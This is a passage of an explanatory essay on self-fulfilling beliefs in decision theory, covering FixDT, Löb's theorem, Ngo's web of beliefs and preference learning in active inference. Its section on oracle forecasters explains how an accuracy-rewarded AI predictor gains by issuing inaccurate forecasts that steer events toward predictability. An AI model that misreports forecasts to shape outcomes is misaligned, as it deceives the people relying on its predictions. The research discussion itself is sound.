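So far, the agent chooses its credences first and then, presumably, its actions. Demski proposes to combine the two choices by wiring the agent's body to its credences. If a robot's motor turns on when the robot is confident that it will, the robot can run the motor by adopting that credence. It needs no separate list of possible actions, because an action is any part of the world that responds to what the agent believes. Demski says his fingers respond to what he expects them to type, much as troops respond to where their general expects them to go.

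This resembles active inference, but in active inference the prediction that raises an arm is false when the movement begins. FixDT does not allow the robot to believe that the motor will run unless the motor will in fact run, given that belief.

Suppose that the motor consults the robot's credence *p* three times. Each time, it gets a "yes" with probability *p*, and it turns on if it gets at least two. The probability that it turns on is then

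f(p) = 3p² − 2p³.

The fixed points are the solutions of 3p² − 2p³ = p, which rearranges to p(2p − 1)(p − 1) = 0, so they are 0, 1/2 and 1. If the robot gets a utility of 1 when the motor runs and 0 when it doesn't, the expected utilities at these points are also 0, 1/2 and 1. The robot therefore becomes certain that the motor will run, and the motor runs.

The fixed points differ in what happens to credences near them. Suppose the robot starts with a slightly inaccurate credence, sees how often the motor runs, adopts that frequency as its new credence, and repeats this several times.

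| Round | Starting at 0.4 | Starting at 0.5 | Starting at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.97 |

The fixed points at 0 and 1 attract nearby credences, while the one at 1/2 repels them. Each round multiplies a credence's small distance from a fixed point by roughly the slope of the curve there, 6p(1 − p). At 1/2 the slope is 1.5, so the distance grows by about half each round. At 0 and 1 the slope is zero, so the distance quickly disappears. In the newspaper example, the fixed points at 10% and 90% attract nearby credences and the one at 60% repels them.

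In FixDT, credences take the place of decisions, but they don't become desires. If another robot had the same map and motor but preferred silence, it would become certain, correctly, that the motor would stay off. The robots differ in their utility functions, which the theory takes as given and no fixed point determines, so a Humean can accept all of this. Richard Ngo has proposed an alternative in which goals are pressures within a web of beliefs, so nothing outside the web has to pick the best fixed point.

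### Why the agent may never learn what it controls

An engineer could give the robot the correct map from the start, but Demski wants the robot to learn which parts of the world respond to its credences. This is difficult because the robot observes only whether the motor ran, not a probability.

In the method he considers, the agent's map is a weighted average of several hypotheses, each of which is itself a map. A hypothesis gains weight if it pushed the agent's credence towards what then happened, and loses weight if it pushed the other way.

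Suppose the robot wants the motor to run and has two hypotheses. The true one is 3p² − 2p³. The false one is p/2, according to which the motor always runs half as often as the robot expects. Demski uses a false hypothesis of this type, which drags every credence halfway to the bad fixed point. If the robot gives both hypotheses equal weight, its map is

b(p) = ½(3p² − 2p³) + ½(p/2).

Zero is still a fixed point. To find any others, we set *b*(*p*) equal to *p* and divide by *p*, which leaves p² − 1.5p + 0.75 = 0. This equation has no real solution, so zero is the only fixed point and the robot must be certain that the motor will stay off. The motor does stay off, as both hypotheses predicted, so neither gains or loses weight. The robot could repeat this forever without discovering that it can run the motor.

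In this example, the good fixed point disappears only if the false hypothesis has more than a fifth of the total weight. If it has a tenth, the robot can hold a credence of about 0.94. The true hypothesis then implies that the motor will run 99% of the time and the false one implies 47%, so a few trials will probably expose the error.

Any agent may leave an option untried because it expects the option to be useless. An ordinary agent can still experiment, for example by pressing a button while doubting that anything will happen. The FixDT robot can't test its motor this way, because it can run the motor only by expecting it to run, and according to its map that expectation would be inaccurate.

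Demski compares the problem to a weakness of futarchy, in which a group uses betting markets to forecast the results of each option before choosing one. Someone who dislikes an option can bet a large sum that it would be a disaster. If the group rejects it, the market cancels the bets and returns the money. The bettor has influenced the decision without taking any risk, because nobody finds out whether the forecast was right.

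He is more hopeful about fixed points that attract nearby credences. If the robot's credence is 0.9, the motor runs 97% of the time, so hypotheses that push the credence higher gain weight. Near 1/2, though, hypotheses that push the credence away from the fixed point do better. Attraction helps only if the robot can already hold a credence near the good fixed point, and in the example above it is stuck at 0, which also attracts. Whether a fixed point attracts also has nothing to do with how good it is, and Demski notes that beliefs may be drawn toward terrible fixed points and away from wonderful ones.

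A reviewer's comment under *FixDT* describes a case in which learning succeeds. An agent watches two switches. One responds to its credences and the other behaves like a fair coin, and the agent initially thinks either switch is equally likely to be the responsive one. The responsive switch exaggerates the agent's credences. If the agent has a credence of 0.68 that this switch will be up, it will be up 85% of the time. The agent can therefore start with a credence of about 0.68 that each switch will take the position it prefers. Only one switch soon shows a clear bias, so the agent learns which one it controls.

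This result depends on how strong the exaggeration is. If the controllable switch followed 3p² − 2p³, the agent's starting map for each switch would be ½(3p² − 2p³) + ¼, and its only fixed point would be 1/2. At that credence both switches behave like fair coins, so the agent could never tell them apart. To avoid this, it would have to start more than two-thirds confident that a particular switch was the controllable one. An agent may therefore be able to learn what it controls, but only if its body responds strongly enough to weak expectations or its first guess is good.

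### Two repairs from active inference

Active inference builds a bias towards success into the agent's predictions. Demski considers two ways to add such a bias to FixDT and finds neither satisfying.

The first is to build helpful actuators (an actuator is a part that moves, such as a motor). Suppose the motor moves the robot's credence halfway to 1 before acting on it. A credence of 0.5 then makes the motor run with probability 0.75, and a credence of 0.75 makes it run with probability 0.875. The only fixed point is 1, and the credence moves toward it as the robot updates to match the motor's behavior. The robot can no longer keep the motor off, but this doesn't matter if it always wants the motor to run.

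Demski objects that the motor must now distinguish good outcomes from bad ones. If the robot's needs varied, the motor would have to determine when running was useful and when it was harmful. It might as well make the whole decision, using the robot's credences as information, which is ordinary decision theory. The repair succeeds by moving the goal from the agent's choice of credences to the wiring of its motor.

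The other repair is to bias the credences themselves. Demski imagines a news network that forecasts how many banks will suffer runs each week. The network has noticed about 5% more runs than it forecasts, whatever number it gives. If it forecasts 100, there are 105, and if it learns from this and forecasts 105, there are about 110. The only forecast that would be exactly right is zero, but honest reporters who start from any higher number keep correcting upward, away from zero.

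The network's executives therefore ask the reporters to cut every forecast by 10%. After a week with 100 runs, they forecast 90, and about 95 happen. The week after that they forecast 85, and about 89 happen. The number of runs eventually approaches zero.

Demski objects that once the reporters adjust the numbers to get a better result, the numbers are no longer forecasts in the usual sense and lose the advantages of accurate probabilities. He adds that viewers may notice the bias and correct for it, in which case the runs will increase as before. He admits that the method will sometimes work, depending on whether viewers react to the published number or to what they can infer about the network's real opinion. A reflex arc can't make that inference, which may be why biased predictions explain how an arm moves more plausibly than how to calm a crowd.

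### Forecasters who prefer predictable events

The newspaper and the news network chose forecasts partly for their consequences. Oesterheld and colleagues show that even a forecaster rewarded only for accuracy may have a reason to be inaccurate if the forecaster can influence events. They focus on proposals for "oracle" AI systems, which would only answer questions and have no goals in the outside world, but the argument applies equally to people.

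A proper scoring rule is one under which forecasters who can't influence an event get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. The quadratic rule, for example, penalises the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the forecast is *p* and the true probability is *q*, the expected penalty is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

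The first term measures how inaccurate the forecast is, and the second measures how unpredictable the event is. A forecaster who can't change *q* can reduce only the first term, so she reports *q*. If her forecast affects *q*, she can also reduce the second term by making the event more predictable.

Suppose that voters like to back a winner, so if a pollster forecasts that a candidate will win with probability *p*, the true probability becomes 0.36 + 0.4*p*. The only forecast that matches the true probability it produces is 60%, which has an expected penalty of 0.24. If the pollster says 80% instead, the true probability rises to 68%, and her expected penalty falls to 0.232, the lowest she can achieve. Of this, 0.014 is for inaccuracy and 0.218 is for unpredictability. If her influence were slightly stronger, making the true probability 0.3 + 0.5*p*, her best forecast would be that the candidate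 was certain to win, although the true probability would then be only 80%.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule, not just the quadratic one, fails in some cases, even when there is exactly one fixed point. They also prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point unless it is at the edge of the range. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, found that penalising forecasters for discovered misreports doesn't restore honesty either.

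To see how large the errors might be, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random ways in which a forecast of five possible outcomes could affect their probabilities. In the 948 cases that their program finished, the average straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities, treated as points in space, was 0.10. The forecast's average distance from the fixed point was 0.15. These toy models don't show how much influence real forecasters have.

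If there is a known limit on how strongly forecasts affect events, a suitable scoring rule can make the errors as small as one likes for events with only two outcomes. The rule is impractical, however, because the stakes must be enormously higher for some probabilities than for others. No proper scoring rule can make the errors arbitrarily small for events with three or more outcomes.

Even a forecaster limited to fixed points would prefer some of them to others. In the newspaper example, the quadratic penalty is 0.09 for a forecast of 10%, 0.24 for 60% and 0.09 for 90%. The forecaster would avoid the middle forecast but wouldn't care whether the bank had a 10% or a 90% chance of failing. In effect, it would prefer events to be predictable. This preference is an instrumental desire, produced by the forecaster's desire to score well on accuracy and its knowledge that forecasts have effects.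 It has nothing to do with describing the world as it is, but it is not a forecast that has turned into a desire.

A different training method avoids this. The forecaster treats the last set of true probabilities as fixed, matches its forecast to them, and repeats, instead of looking for the forecast that scores best after all its effects. Oesterheld and colleagues show that under suitable conditions this process leads to a fixed point, as it does in the table for the motor. The starting forecast determines which fixed point it reaches. If the newspaper starts at 50%, its forecast will drift down to 10%, while if it starts at 70%, its forecast will drift up to 90%. The forecaster has no preference between these results, even though the depositors would prefer one of them.

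Conditional forecasts don't solve the problem on their own. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules generally still fail, because the forecaster can influence which option people choose and therefore which of its forecasts they can check. One of their remedies is to score the forecaster on an unbiased estimate of how far its forecast is from the true probabilities. For the quadratic rule, this means penalising only the squared distance between the two, so the forecaster gains nothing by making events more predictable.

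### Taking five dollars instead of ten

A belief can also make itself true through logic alone, even against the agent's interests. In *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a computer program has to choose between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill, and its goal is to get as much money as possible. It uses its own code and the rules of the game to search for a proof that taking the five leads to more money than taking the ten. If it finds one, it takes the five. If it searches for a long time without finding one, it takes the ten.

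There should be no such proof, since 10 is more than 5. But if the program searches for long enough, it will find one. The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. If □P means "there is a proof of P", the theorem is

□(□P → P) → □P.

In words, if one can prove that P would be true if it had a proof, then one can prove P. Let P be the statement "if the program takes 5, it gets 5, and if it takes 10, it gets 0". The argument then has four steps:

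1. Suppose that there is a proof of P. The program will find it and conclude that 5 is the better choice, so it will take 5.
2. The first half of P is then true, because the program takes 5 and gets 5. The second half is also true, because in standard logic "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, and the program doesn't take 10.
3. So if there is a proof of P, P is true. The program can work this out from its own code.
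4. By Löb's theorem, there is therefore a proof of P. The program finds it and takes the five dollars.

Every step is valid, and P is true. The program mistakenly treats "if it takes 10, it gets 0" as information about what would happen if it took the ten dollars. The statement is true only because the program won't take the ten dollars. More computation wouldn't help, because the program finds the proof by computing for long enough.

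This program takes 10 by default and 5 if it finds a proof, which may look like a trick. Demski and Garrabrant consider a fairer program that accepts the first proof it finds about the results of both actions. If it checks short proofs first, it will take the ten dollars, because there is a short, direct proof that each bill is worth its face value. But if the rules of the game are hard to analyse, the misleading proof may be shorter.

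Making the program slightly uncertain about its own behaviour often doesn't help either. Suppose a robot almost always turns left, and would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It may then associate turning right with being broken and everything else that goes wrong when it is. If that is why it keeps turning left, it has learned nothing about the road on the right. Occasional random actions would give it evidence about that road, but Demski and Garrabrant point out that a random act may have different results from a settled habit. For instance, an employer who can read a guard's character might overlook one random theft but would never hire someone disposed to steal.

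According to *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020), an agent that always obeys proofs about its own actions could end up taking any action, whether it found the proof itself or an opponent supplied it. The agent can avoid this by being willing to defy such proofs. Suppose an agent choosing between five and ten dollars would take the ten if it found a proof that it takes the five. Such a proof would then lead to a contradiction, so no sound system of reasoning can contain one. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) proposes changing the logic instead. It shows that the usual formal rules for knowledge and belief become inconsistent when an agent can reason about its own reasoning, and offers two weaker sets of rules.

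Löb's theorem can also lead to good results. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes a program called FairBot, which cooperates with another program if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. When two FairBots play each other, mutual cooperation and mutual refusal would both be consistent. But a proof that they cooperate would make them cooperate, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists and both programs cooperate.

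A FixDT agent with the right map would take the ten-dollar bill. "I will take five" and "I will take ten" are both fixed points of that map, and the agent would choose the second because ten dollars are worth more. The proof-based program has the same preference for money, but it never compares the two. If a false hypothesis has removed "I will take ten" from the fixed points of the FixDT agent's map, the agent will take the five dollars every time and never see evidence that it could have had ten.

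## Goals as pressures on a web of beliefs

FixDT treats actions as beliefs but leaves goals in a separate utility function, which ranks the fixed points. In 2026 the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed treating goals as beliefs too. He describes an agent as a web of beliefs, in which actions are beliefs that make themselves true and goals are beliefs that are pulled toward higher probability. He dislikes FixDT's ranking because an agent would have to find every fixed point before it could act, and because comparing them brings back puzzles like the choice between five and ten dollars.

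### Beliefs that agree only with their neighbours

People often hold beliefs that contradict each other, whereas a single probability distribution can't contradict itself. A man may think he is careful with money and also know, when asked about last month, that he spent more than he earned. In Ngo's web, each belief usually agrees with the beliefs near it but may conflict with distant ones. Concepts connect the beliefs. For example, someone who sees the front half of a cat coming round a corner expects the back half to follow, because the concept of a cat links the two.

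Ngo takes part of this picture from probabilistic dependency graphs, which can hold conflicting probabilities. *Local Inconsistency Resolution* (Samiei, Shakerinava et al., 2026) explains how to measure the conflict by finding the single distribution that best fits all the agent's probabilities, weighted by the agent's confidence in each. The remaining misfit is the inconsistency. An agent can reduce it by attending to a few beliefs at a time and adjusting only those it controls.

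Ngo takes his account of actions from FixDT, and he draws the boundary between beliefs and actions loosely. If voters help a candidate because they can see that she sincerely expects to win, her expectation works partly as an action. Ngo thinks this account explains procrastination better than theories in which agents do whatever they judge best. A student may conclude that she should start her essay tonight and still not start, because long habit leads her to expect that she won't.

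### The runner who fixes her credence in winning

Active inference, as Ngo reads it, stores a goal as a belief with an artificially high credence. He tests the idea on a runner with a race next month. She thinks she has a 0.36 chance of winning if she trains and 0.04 if she doesn't. If *t* is her credence that she will train, then

P(win) = 0.36*t* + 0.04(1 − *t*).

She starts with *t* at 0.25, which makes P(win) 0.09 + 0.03, or 0.12. Suppose she wants to win, and her brain represents this by fixing P(win) at 0.28. If her beliefs about what training does stay the same, *t* has to rise to 0.75. Her credence about training is self-fulfilling, so she now has a 75% chance of training, and her real chance of winning has more than doubled.

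That is progress, but a runner who cares only about winning should train with probability 1. Ngo attributes the 0.75 to her starting credence of 0.25, but in this equation it follows from the choice of 0.28, whatever *t* was before. His explanation does fit an agent that chooses by supposing it has succeeded. Given that the runner wins, the probability that she trained is 0.09/0.12, which is also 0.75, and this figure does depend on her starting credence.

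The other fault appears if she fixes P(win) at 0.5. Even certain training gives her only 0.36, so she has to change what she believes about training. She might decide that it works better than it does, then that her rivals are slow, then that her bad knee won't matter. The same thing can happen at 0.28. If she leaves *t* at 0.25 and becomes certain that training guarantees victory, P(win) is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.28, so her beliefs are consistent again although she trains no more than before.

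Ngo says he may be missing something in the full theory of active inference. His criticism applies to agents with optimistic priors, but not to planning agents that keep their preferences separate from their predictions.

### Drives and anchors

Ngo's repair is to replace fixed credences with drives. He suggests that a goal depends on a drive, a force that pulls a credence upward without setting its final value. Evidence supplies opposing forces, which he calls anchors, and the web settles when drives and anchors balance. A drive on "I will win" pulls on every belief connected to it. Years of experience anchor the runner's beliefs about what training does, but her credence that she will train moves furthest because it has no such anchor. Whatever value that credence takes will turn out to be accurate.

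He gives no equations, but a simple version shows how this could work. Suppose each anchor behaves like a spring, so that moving a belief twice as far takes twice the force, and let *r* be the strength of the drive relative to the springs. The drive pulls on each belief in proportion to its effect on P(win). The runner's credences then settle at

P(win | train) = 0.36 + *rt*

P(win | no training) = 0.04 + *r*(1 − *t*),

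and the drive pushes *t* upward as long as the first is larger than the second. If *r* is 0.1, *t* rises to 1 and she trains for certain, but she overestimates her chance of winning at 0.46. If *r* is 0.01, she still trains for certain and her estimate is 0.37. At 0.001 it is 0.361. The weaker the drive, the more accurate her beliefs, and her action is the same.

A strong drive can do harm. Suppose *r* is 0.7 and *t* starts at 0.25. Before she changes her plans, her confidence of winning shifts to 0.535 if she trains and 0.565 if she doesn't. Training now looks slightly worse than staying at home, so *t* falls to zero. She ends up staying at home, 74% confident that she will win a race she has a 4% chance of winning.

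Drives also explain a case that fixed credences can't. An online commenter recalls running as fast as he could for a train he believed he had missed, and catching it because it was late. He intended to catch it but didn't expect to. If wanting to catch a train meant having a high credence that one will, he wouldn't have wanted to catch this one. But a drive can raise his credence that he will run almost to certainty, while the timetable keeps his credence that he will catch the train close to zero.

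### Vanishingly small drives

Ngo defines a fully rational agent as the limit in which drives become arbitrarily small compared with anchors. He credits the idea to a researcher known as Davidad, who called it "nilpotent preferences". (In algebra, a nilpotent quantity gives zero when multiplied by itself enough times, and some mathematicians use such quantities to represent infinitely small changes.) Davidad first described a preference distribution that approaches the agent's beliefs, and later suggested dropping the distribution and keeping only the directions in which preferences push.

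In the limit, the relative strengths of the drives act as a utility function. Suppose training raises the runner's chance of winning by 0.32 but lowers her chance of a restful month by 0.5. If her drive to win is twice as strong as her drive to rest, the net push towards training is 2 × 0.32 − 0.5, or 0.14, so she trains. Shrinking both drives by the same factor keeps the net push positive. If only the drive to win shrinks by half, the net push is −0.18 and she rests, which is why Ngo says that all the drives must shrink in proportion.

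Samiei and colleagues prove a similar result for their graphs. They add a component they nickname Faith, which makes an outcome less credible the less desirable it is. The agent can't change Faith, so it chooses the action that leaves the least conflict between Faith and its other beliefs. If the agent's confidence in its beliefs about the world is unlimited and Faith's weight is limited, that action is the one with the highest expected utility. If instead Faith's weight is unlimited and that confidence is limited, the agent picks whatever action would be best in the most favourable circumstances, however unlikely.

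Between these extremes, the agent is too willing to gamble. Suppose a safe action is always worth 5, while a gamble is worth 10 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise, for an average of 2. By their measure, the agent prefers the gamble once Faith has more than about 0.28 times the weight of the agent's belief about the odds. At that point, the compromise with the least conflict gives the lucky result a probability of 0.8. Ngo suspects that this approach has the same problems as fixing a credence. He seems too pessimistic, since Faith adds a pressure without fixing any credence, and an agent with firm beliefs acts exactly as a utility maximiser would.

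The limit has drawbacks, however. In the spring model, a drive a tenth as strong takes about ten times as long to change the runner's plans, so the time an agent takes to act grows without bound as its drives approach zero. The limit also requires that nothing anchors beliefs about one's own actions. If the runner's record holds *t* at 0.25 as firmly as her other beliefs, a drive with *r* at 0.1 raises *t* only to about 0.28, and a weaker drive raises it less. Ngo lists habit among the things that shape what people expect to do, so an agent with tiny drives would have accurate beliefs but might never break a habit.

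A Humean can also point out that the drives are not beliefs. Ngo guesses that in people these drives are desires that evolution built in, and that they act on simple beliefs such as "I will feel pleasure tomorrow". "I'll finish my dissertation soon" counts as a goal because its credence responds to those drives. This neatly explains how a belief can come to work as a goal, but it takes the basic desires as given, much as FixDT takes its utility function as given.

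Ngo's earlier essay *On Goal-Models* gives goals more content than drives have. An architect who sets out to build a great cathedral has a detailed picture of how its parts should fit together, but may have no idea how to score a cathedral that falls short. A drive supplies only a direction, so for the web of beliefs to explain the architect's goal, the picture has to come from her other beliefs. Ngo has not yet worked out how simple drives would produce such a picture.

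### What Ngo leaves open

A web of beliefs may settle in a bad equilibrium, as the runner's did when she stayed on her sofa. FixDT's agent could choose the best fixed point directly, but a web changes only in response to the pressures on its current beliefs. Ngo tentatively suggests that the agent might escape by exploring a hypothetical, such as a month of hard training, without letting its existing beliefs interfere, and gradually shifting probability towards it.

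Another difficulty is that webs, in Ngo's view, implicitly follow evidential decision theory, which values an action by how good it would be to learn that one had done it. The runner's drive favours training because people who train win more often. It would favour training just as much if training were useless and only fast runners bothered with it. Ngo hopes that webs might avoid such errors, but he has no argument yet that they do.

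He is also unsure whether an agent needs beliefs about its self-fulfilling beliefs, and beliefs about those, which might require something like Löb's theorem. And he can't yet say what makes a belief true when it uses high-level concepts, since a concept such as "cat" is more or less useful, not true or false. This makes it hard to say what constrains such a belief. His more ambitious, longer-term hope is that all intelligent beings form one huge web, in which a single agent is a dense region whose beliefs respond mostly to one another.

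### A plan that feels like a prediction

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2025), in *Eliezer’s Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, rejects this kind of unification, although he reports an experience that seems to support it. Like William James's man in the freezing bedroom, he sometimes has trouble getting up. On rare occasions he puts an image of himself getting out of bed into his "pending motor plan", and a few seconds later he gets up. The image feels like a prediction, but he regards it as a plan because its role is to control his body.

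He insists that he isn't talking himself into believing he will get up. That would breach what he calls the "epistemic-instrumental firewall", which separates questions of fact from the consequences of believing the answers. He grants that people who convince themselves that their beliefs come true may get results, since the conviction can overwrite the same motor plan, but he thinks they could change the plan directly and leave their beliefs alone.

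Yudkowsky explains the feeling as an accident of biology. The brain already had machinery for prediction and reused some of it to send control signals, much as the body uses superoxide, a dangerously reactive by-product of metabolism, as a chemical messenger. He adds that Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, kept prediction and planning entirely separate and played very well. In the discussion under the essay, he compares the equations of active inference to a town sign that adds together the town's elevation, population and founding year.

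Deep Blue is a good counterexample to the claim that planning must be a form of prediction. Yudkowsky's account of the brain has weaker support, because it rests on introspection that he expects almost no reader to recognise. He also says that the stored image updates partly from past experience. A state that is updated by what happened and also controls what happens next looks a lot like one of Millikan's two-sided representations, even if it evolved by accident.

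A commenter in the same discussion replied that the separation works only for an agent with a few options. Nobody can compare every possible blog post before writing one. A writer has to decide on parts, such as which reader to aim at and whether to include a certain idea, and the value of each part depends on the others. Suppose the possible results are worth the following:

| | With the idea | Without it |
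|---|---|---|
| Written for Alice | 10 | 2 |
| Written for Bob | 0 | 6 |

If the writer thinks there is a 20% chance that she will include the idea, writing for Alice has an expected value of 3.6 and writing for Bob 4.8. She writes for Bob, then sensibly leaves the idea out, and gets 6. If she had thought the chance was 50%, the values would have been 6 for Alice and 3 for Bob, so she would have written for Alice, included the idea and got 10. The two forecasts lead to different posts, and when she is considering whether to include the idea, she needs to decide rather than predict what she will do.

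She could compare all four combinations and pick the best without predicting anything about herself, but twenty yes-or-no choices give more than a million combinations. The commenter therefore has a strong case that any agent with limited time must predict its own future choices. Deep Blue simplified this problem by assuming that it would play the best move it could find on later turns, so its predictions about itself came out of its planning.

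The example shows that a plan and a forecast can depend on each other so closely that an agent has to keep switching between them. It doesn't show that predicting and planning are the same. The 20% measures how likely the writer is to include the idea, while the table measures how good the results would be, and she can revise one without changing the other.

### Believing in a bakery

At an early session of the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, organisers asked volunteers to write down something they believed. They expected predictions but got answers like "kindness" and "the environment". In *Believing In*, Anna Salamon (2024) writes that she first took these answers as a sign of confusion, but later concluded that the volunteers were describing what they believed in. On her account, believing in a project means investing in it, or thinking that it is worth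 investing in. She compares ordinary beliefs to bets on outcomes that the belief doesn't affect, and "believing in" to backing a crowdfunding campaign, which helps the project happen.

A man who believes in his bakery may put his savings into it and keep going through hard times, yet not be very surprised if it fails. He is strongly committed to the bakery but has moderate credence that it will succeed. Some of the same rules apply to both commitment and credence. If his plans assume 200 customers a day, his picture of the queue, the staff and the ovens should allow for that many. He can also learn from experience that the bakery isn't worth believing in. But he should prefer to believe in good things, and the same preference would make his predictions less accurate.

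Salamon's most useful example is a difficult email. She might "believe in" finishing it in three hours while still expecting it to take ten, since the printer may break or the phone may ring. The three-hour target is a better guide than the ten-hour forecast because it helps her choose consistently which sentences deserve another draft, instead of spending ten minutes on one word and rushing the main point.

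Salamon says she learned to separate her targets from her predictions partly by playing difficult games for about 20 hours, trying to win while knowing she probably wouldn't. One person's experience is slight evidence, but it suggests that people can keep the two separate and that they don't do so automatically.

One reader of the essay argues that "believing in" is an ordinary belief that something will repay investment, plus a public commitment, and that the three-hour target for the email is a mild form of self-deception. The first point seems right about the bakery. The second is less fair, because Salamon would tell anyone who asked that the email will probably take ten hours. Her test for deception is roughly whether a statement would still have its intended effect if listeners could see the process that produced it. A baker's "I believe in this place" passes if his staff would still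 join him after seeing his real estimate of the odds.

### When wanting leaks into believing

Ngo accepts that in any web with drives of ordinary size, desires will distort beliefs at least a little. Another online writer argued in March 2026 that this distortion does serious damage, and that people should keep their predictions free of goals. On this view, a person should imagine possible futures as impartially as she can, without pressure from her goals. She should choose only what to do now, and trust her future self to make later choices with better information. For example, someone who can't bear the thought of losing a race may refuse to explore futures in which she gets injured, and the easiest way to skip a future is to rate it as improbable. She then neglects her knee and has no plan when it fails.

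The argument is based on the writer's observations of themselves and others, not on experiments. But it raises a problem that the small-drives limit doesn't remove, since a drive too weak to change a credence might still affect which possibilities an agent considers.

Samiei and colleagues show that consistency alone gives an agent no reason to change its situation rather than accept it. When its beliefs, preferences and actions conflict, it can restore harmony by acting differently, by learning to be content, or by believing that things are already fine. They warn that such wishful thinking is likely to create more conflict later, and they prevent it by holding the agent's beliefs about the world fixed while its action changes. This restriction restores the difference between belief and desire, which the single measure of conflict seemed to have removed.

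Hyland and Albarracin (2025), in *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds*, model agents without such a restriction. Their agents have preferences about their own beliefs, so that believing something can be pleasant or useful whether or not it is true. Such an agent chooses the new belief with the highest value of

utility of the belief + α × accuracy − λ × distance from the old belief.

Here α measures how much the agent cares about fitting the evidence, λ measures how costly it finds changing its mind, and the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the agent prefers to believe that *p*, and the utility simply equals its credence in *p*, the best new belief satisfies

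new odds = old odds × e^(1/λ) × (likelihood ratio)^(α/λ).

When α and λ are both 1, this is Bayes' rule with an extra factor of 2.7. The agent's wish has the same effect as evidence that is 2.7 times more likely if *p* is true than if *p* is false.

The effect can be large. An agent that starts with a credence of 0.3 in *p* moves to 0.54 without any evidence, just because it wants *p* to be true. If it then sees evidence that is twice as likely if *p* is false, and counts its wish only once, it ends at 0.37, which is still higher than where it started. A Bayesian with the same prior would have fallen to 0.18. An agent with the same prior and the opposite wish would move to 0.14 without any evidence. Raising λ to 10 brings the two agents with opposite wishes to 0.32 and 0.28, but mainly because it makes both of them slow to change any of their beliefs.

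In Hyland and Albarracin's own simulations, pairs of agents who saw the same evidence also ended up with very different beliefs when α or λ was low. When agents could choose what to look at, those with a low λ chose evidence for the belief they preferred, even if accepting it meant a bigger change of mind. Hyland and Albarracin argue that such biases may be adaptive, since changing one's mind takes effort and can lose a person friends. They cite a study in which American partisans greatly overestimated how harshly their own side would punish dissent. The simulations reproduce familiar human failings only roughly, and Hyland and Albarracin have not yet tested the model on people.

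People are less prone to wishful thinking than an unrestricted version of this model would suggest. A critic of active inference observes that he doesn't keep opening his wallet expecting to find a giant wad of cash. He thinks this is because the brain trains its model of the world on errors in predicting sensory input, and uses rewards to train a separate estimate of how good things are. If he is right, wanting money can motivate someone to work without changing what they expect to see in their wallet.

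## How expectations become lasting values

People who expect something of themselves may come to want it, although wanting money may not make them expect to find it in their wallets. A girl whose whole family assumes she will become a doctor may, at 25, want to be one for its own sake.

Some active inference agents acquire goals from experience much more simply, by counting what happens to them and using the counts to set their preference distribution, C.

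### An agent that learns to like holes

Sajid and colleagues tried this on a simulated frozen lake, a three-by-three grid in which the agent starts in one corner. A Frisbee is on square 6 and a hole is on square 8, or the reverse. Each episode lasts at most 15 steps.

For comparison, the researchers ran an agent with fixed preferences. Its C assigned finding the Frisbee about 3,000 times the probability of falling into the hole. When the Frisbee stayed in one place, the agent's average score was 99.88 out of 100. When they swapped the Frisbee and the hole five times over 500 episodes, the agent recovered after a single episode each time and averaged 98.90. It went to square 6 while the Frisbee was there and stopped when the Frisbee moved, so its interest in any particular square was instrumental.

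Sajid and colleagues then removed the preferences and let the agent learn them. *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning* (2021) gives the rule for this kind of learning as

new count = old count + α × observation.

The observation is 1 for an outcome that just occurred and 0 for the others, and α sets how fast the agent learns. An outcome's preferred probability is, on average, its share of the total count.

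Suppose the agent keeps a count for the ice, the hole and the Frisbee, each count starts at 1, and α is 1. In its first episode it spends three steps on the ice, falls into the hole and stays there for the other twelve. The counts are now 4, 13 and 1, so C gives the hole a probability of 72% and the Frisbee 6%. If the agent then has to choose between the two, and we ignore curiosity, the softmax rule makes it 13 times as likely to choose the hole.

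The simulated agents did much the same, except that they kept separate counts for each time step. Some fell into the hole first, kept falling into it and came to seek it out, while others kept landing on the Frisbee and came to seek that. When the agents also had to learn about the lake, they were curious about every square at first, but after five trials they went straight to the hole. Sajid and colleagues phrase the agent's conclusion as "I am the sort of creature that enjoys spending time in holes".

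They don't regard this as a malfunction. They argue that in active inference, an agent's ultimate goal is to keep up a coherent way of life and persist over time, and that an agent that hides in a hole achieves this. That is true on the simulated lake, where the hole does no harm, but an animal that came to prefer the first trap it fell into would probably not persist for long.

The agent's preference for the hole is terminal, since nothing else in C explains it. But the preference comes only from the agent's record of usually being in a hole, so it is not very stable. After ten episodes like the one above, the hole has a count of 121. If someone filled in the hole and left the agent with the Frisbee for twelve steps an episode, the counts would be level after ten more episodes.

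### The diner who concludes that he loves spaghetti

To criticise this way of learning preferences, Junker and colleagues imagine such an agent in an Italian village with one restaurant. He can't read the menu and doesn't know what he likes. At first he orders a different dish every night, which teaches him what each one is and how it tastes. Then he starts to learn his preferences by ordering at random and keeping a tally of what he orders. Spaghetti happens to get slightly ahead, so he orders it more often, which puts it further ahead. Eventually he decides that he is the sort of creature that enjoys spaghetti, and he eats it for the rest of his life.

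Whether he would eat nothing else depends on how decisively he chooses. Suppose there are two dishes, each starting with a count of 1, and he orders each with probability proportional to its count, as the plain softmax rule implies. In this process, known as Pólya's urn, his diet will settle into a fixed mixture, and every proportion of spaghetti from none to all is equally likely. If he instead strongly favours whichever dish has the higher count, he will end up eating only one. In both cases, the first few evenings largely determine his tastes, and the quality of the food has no effect.

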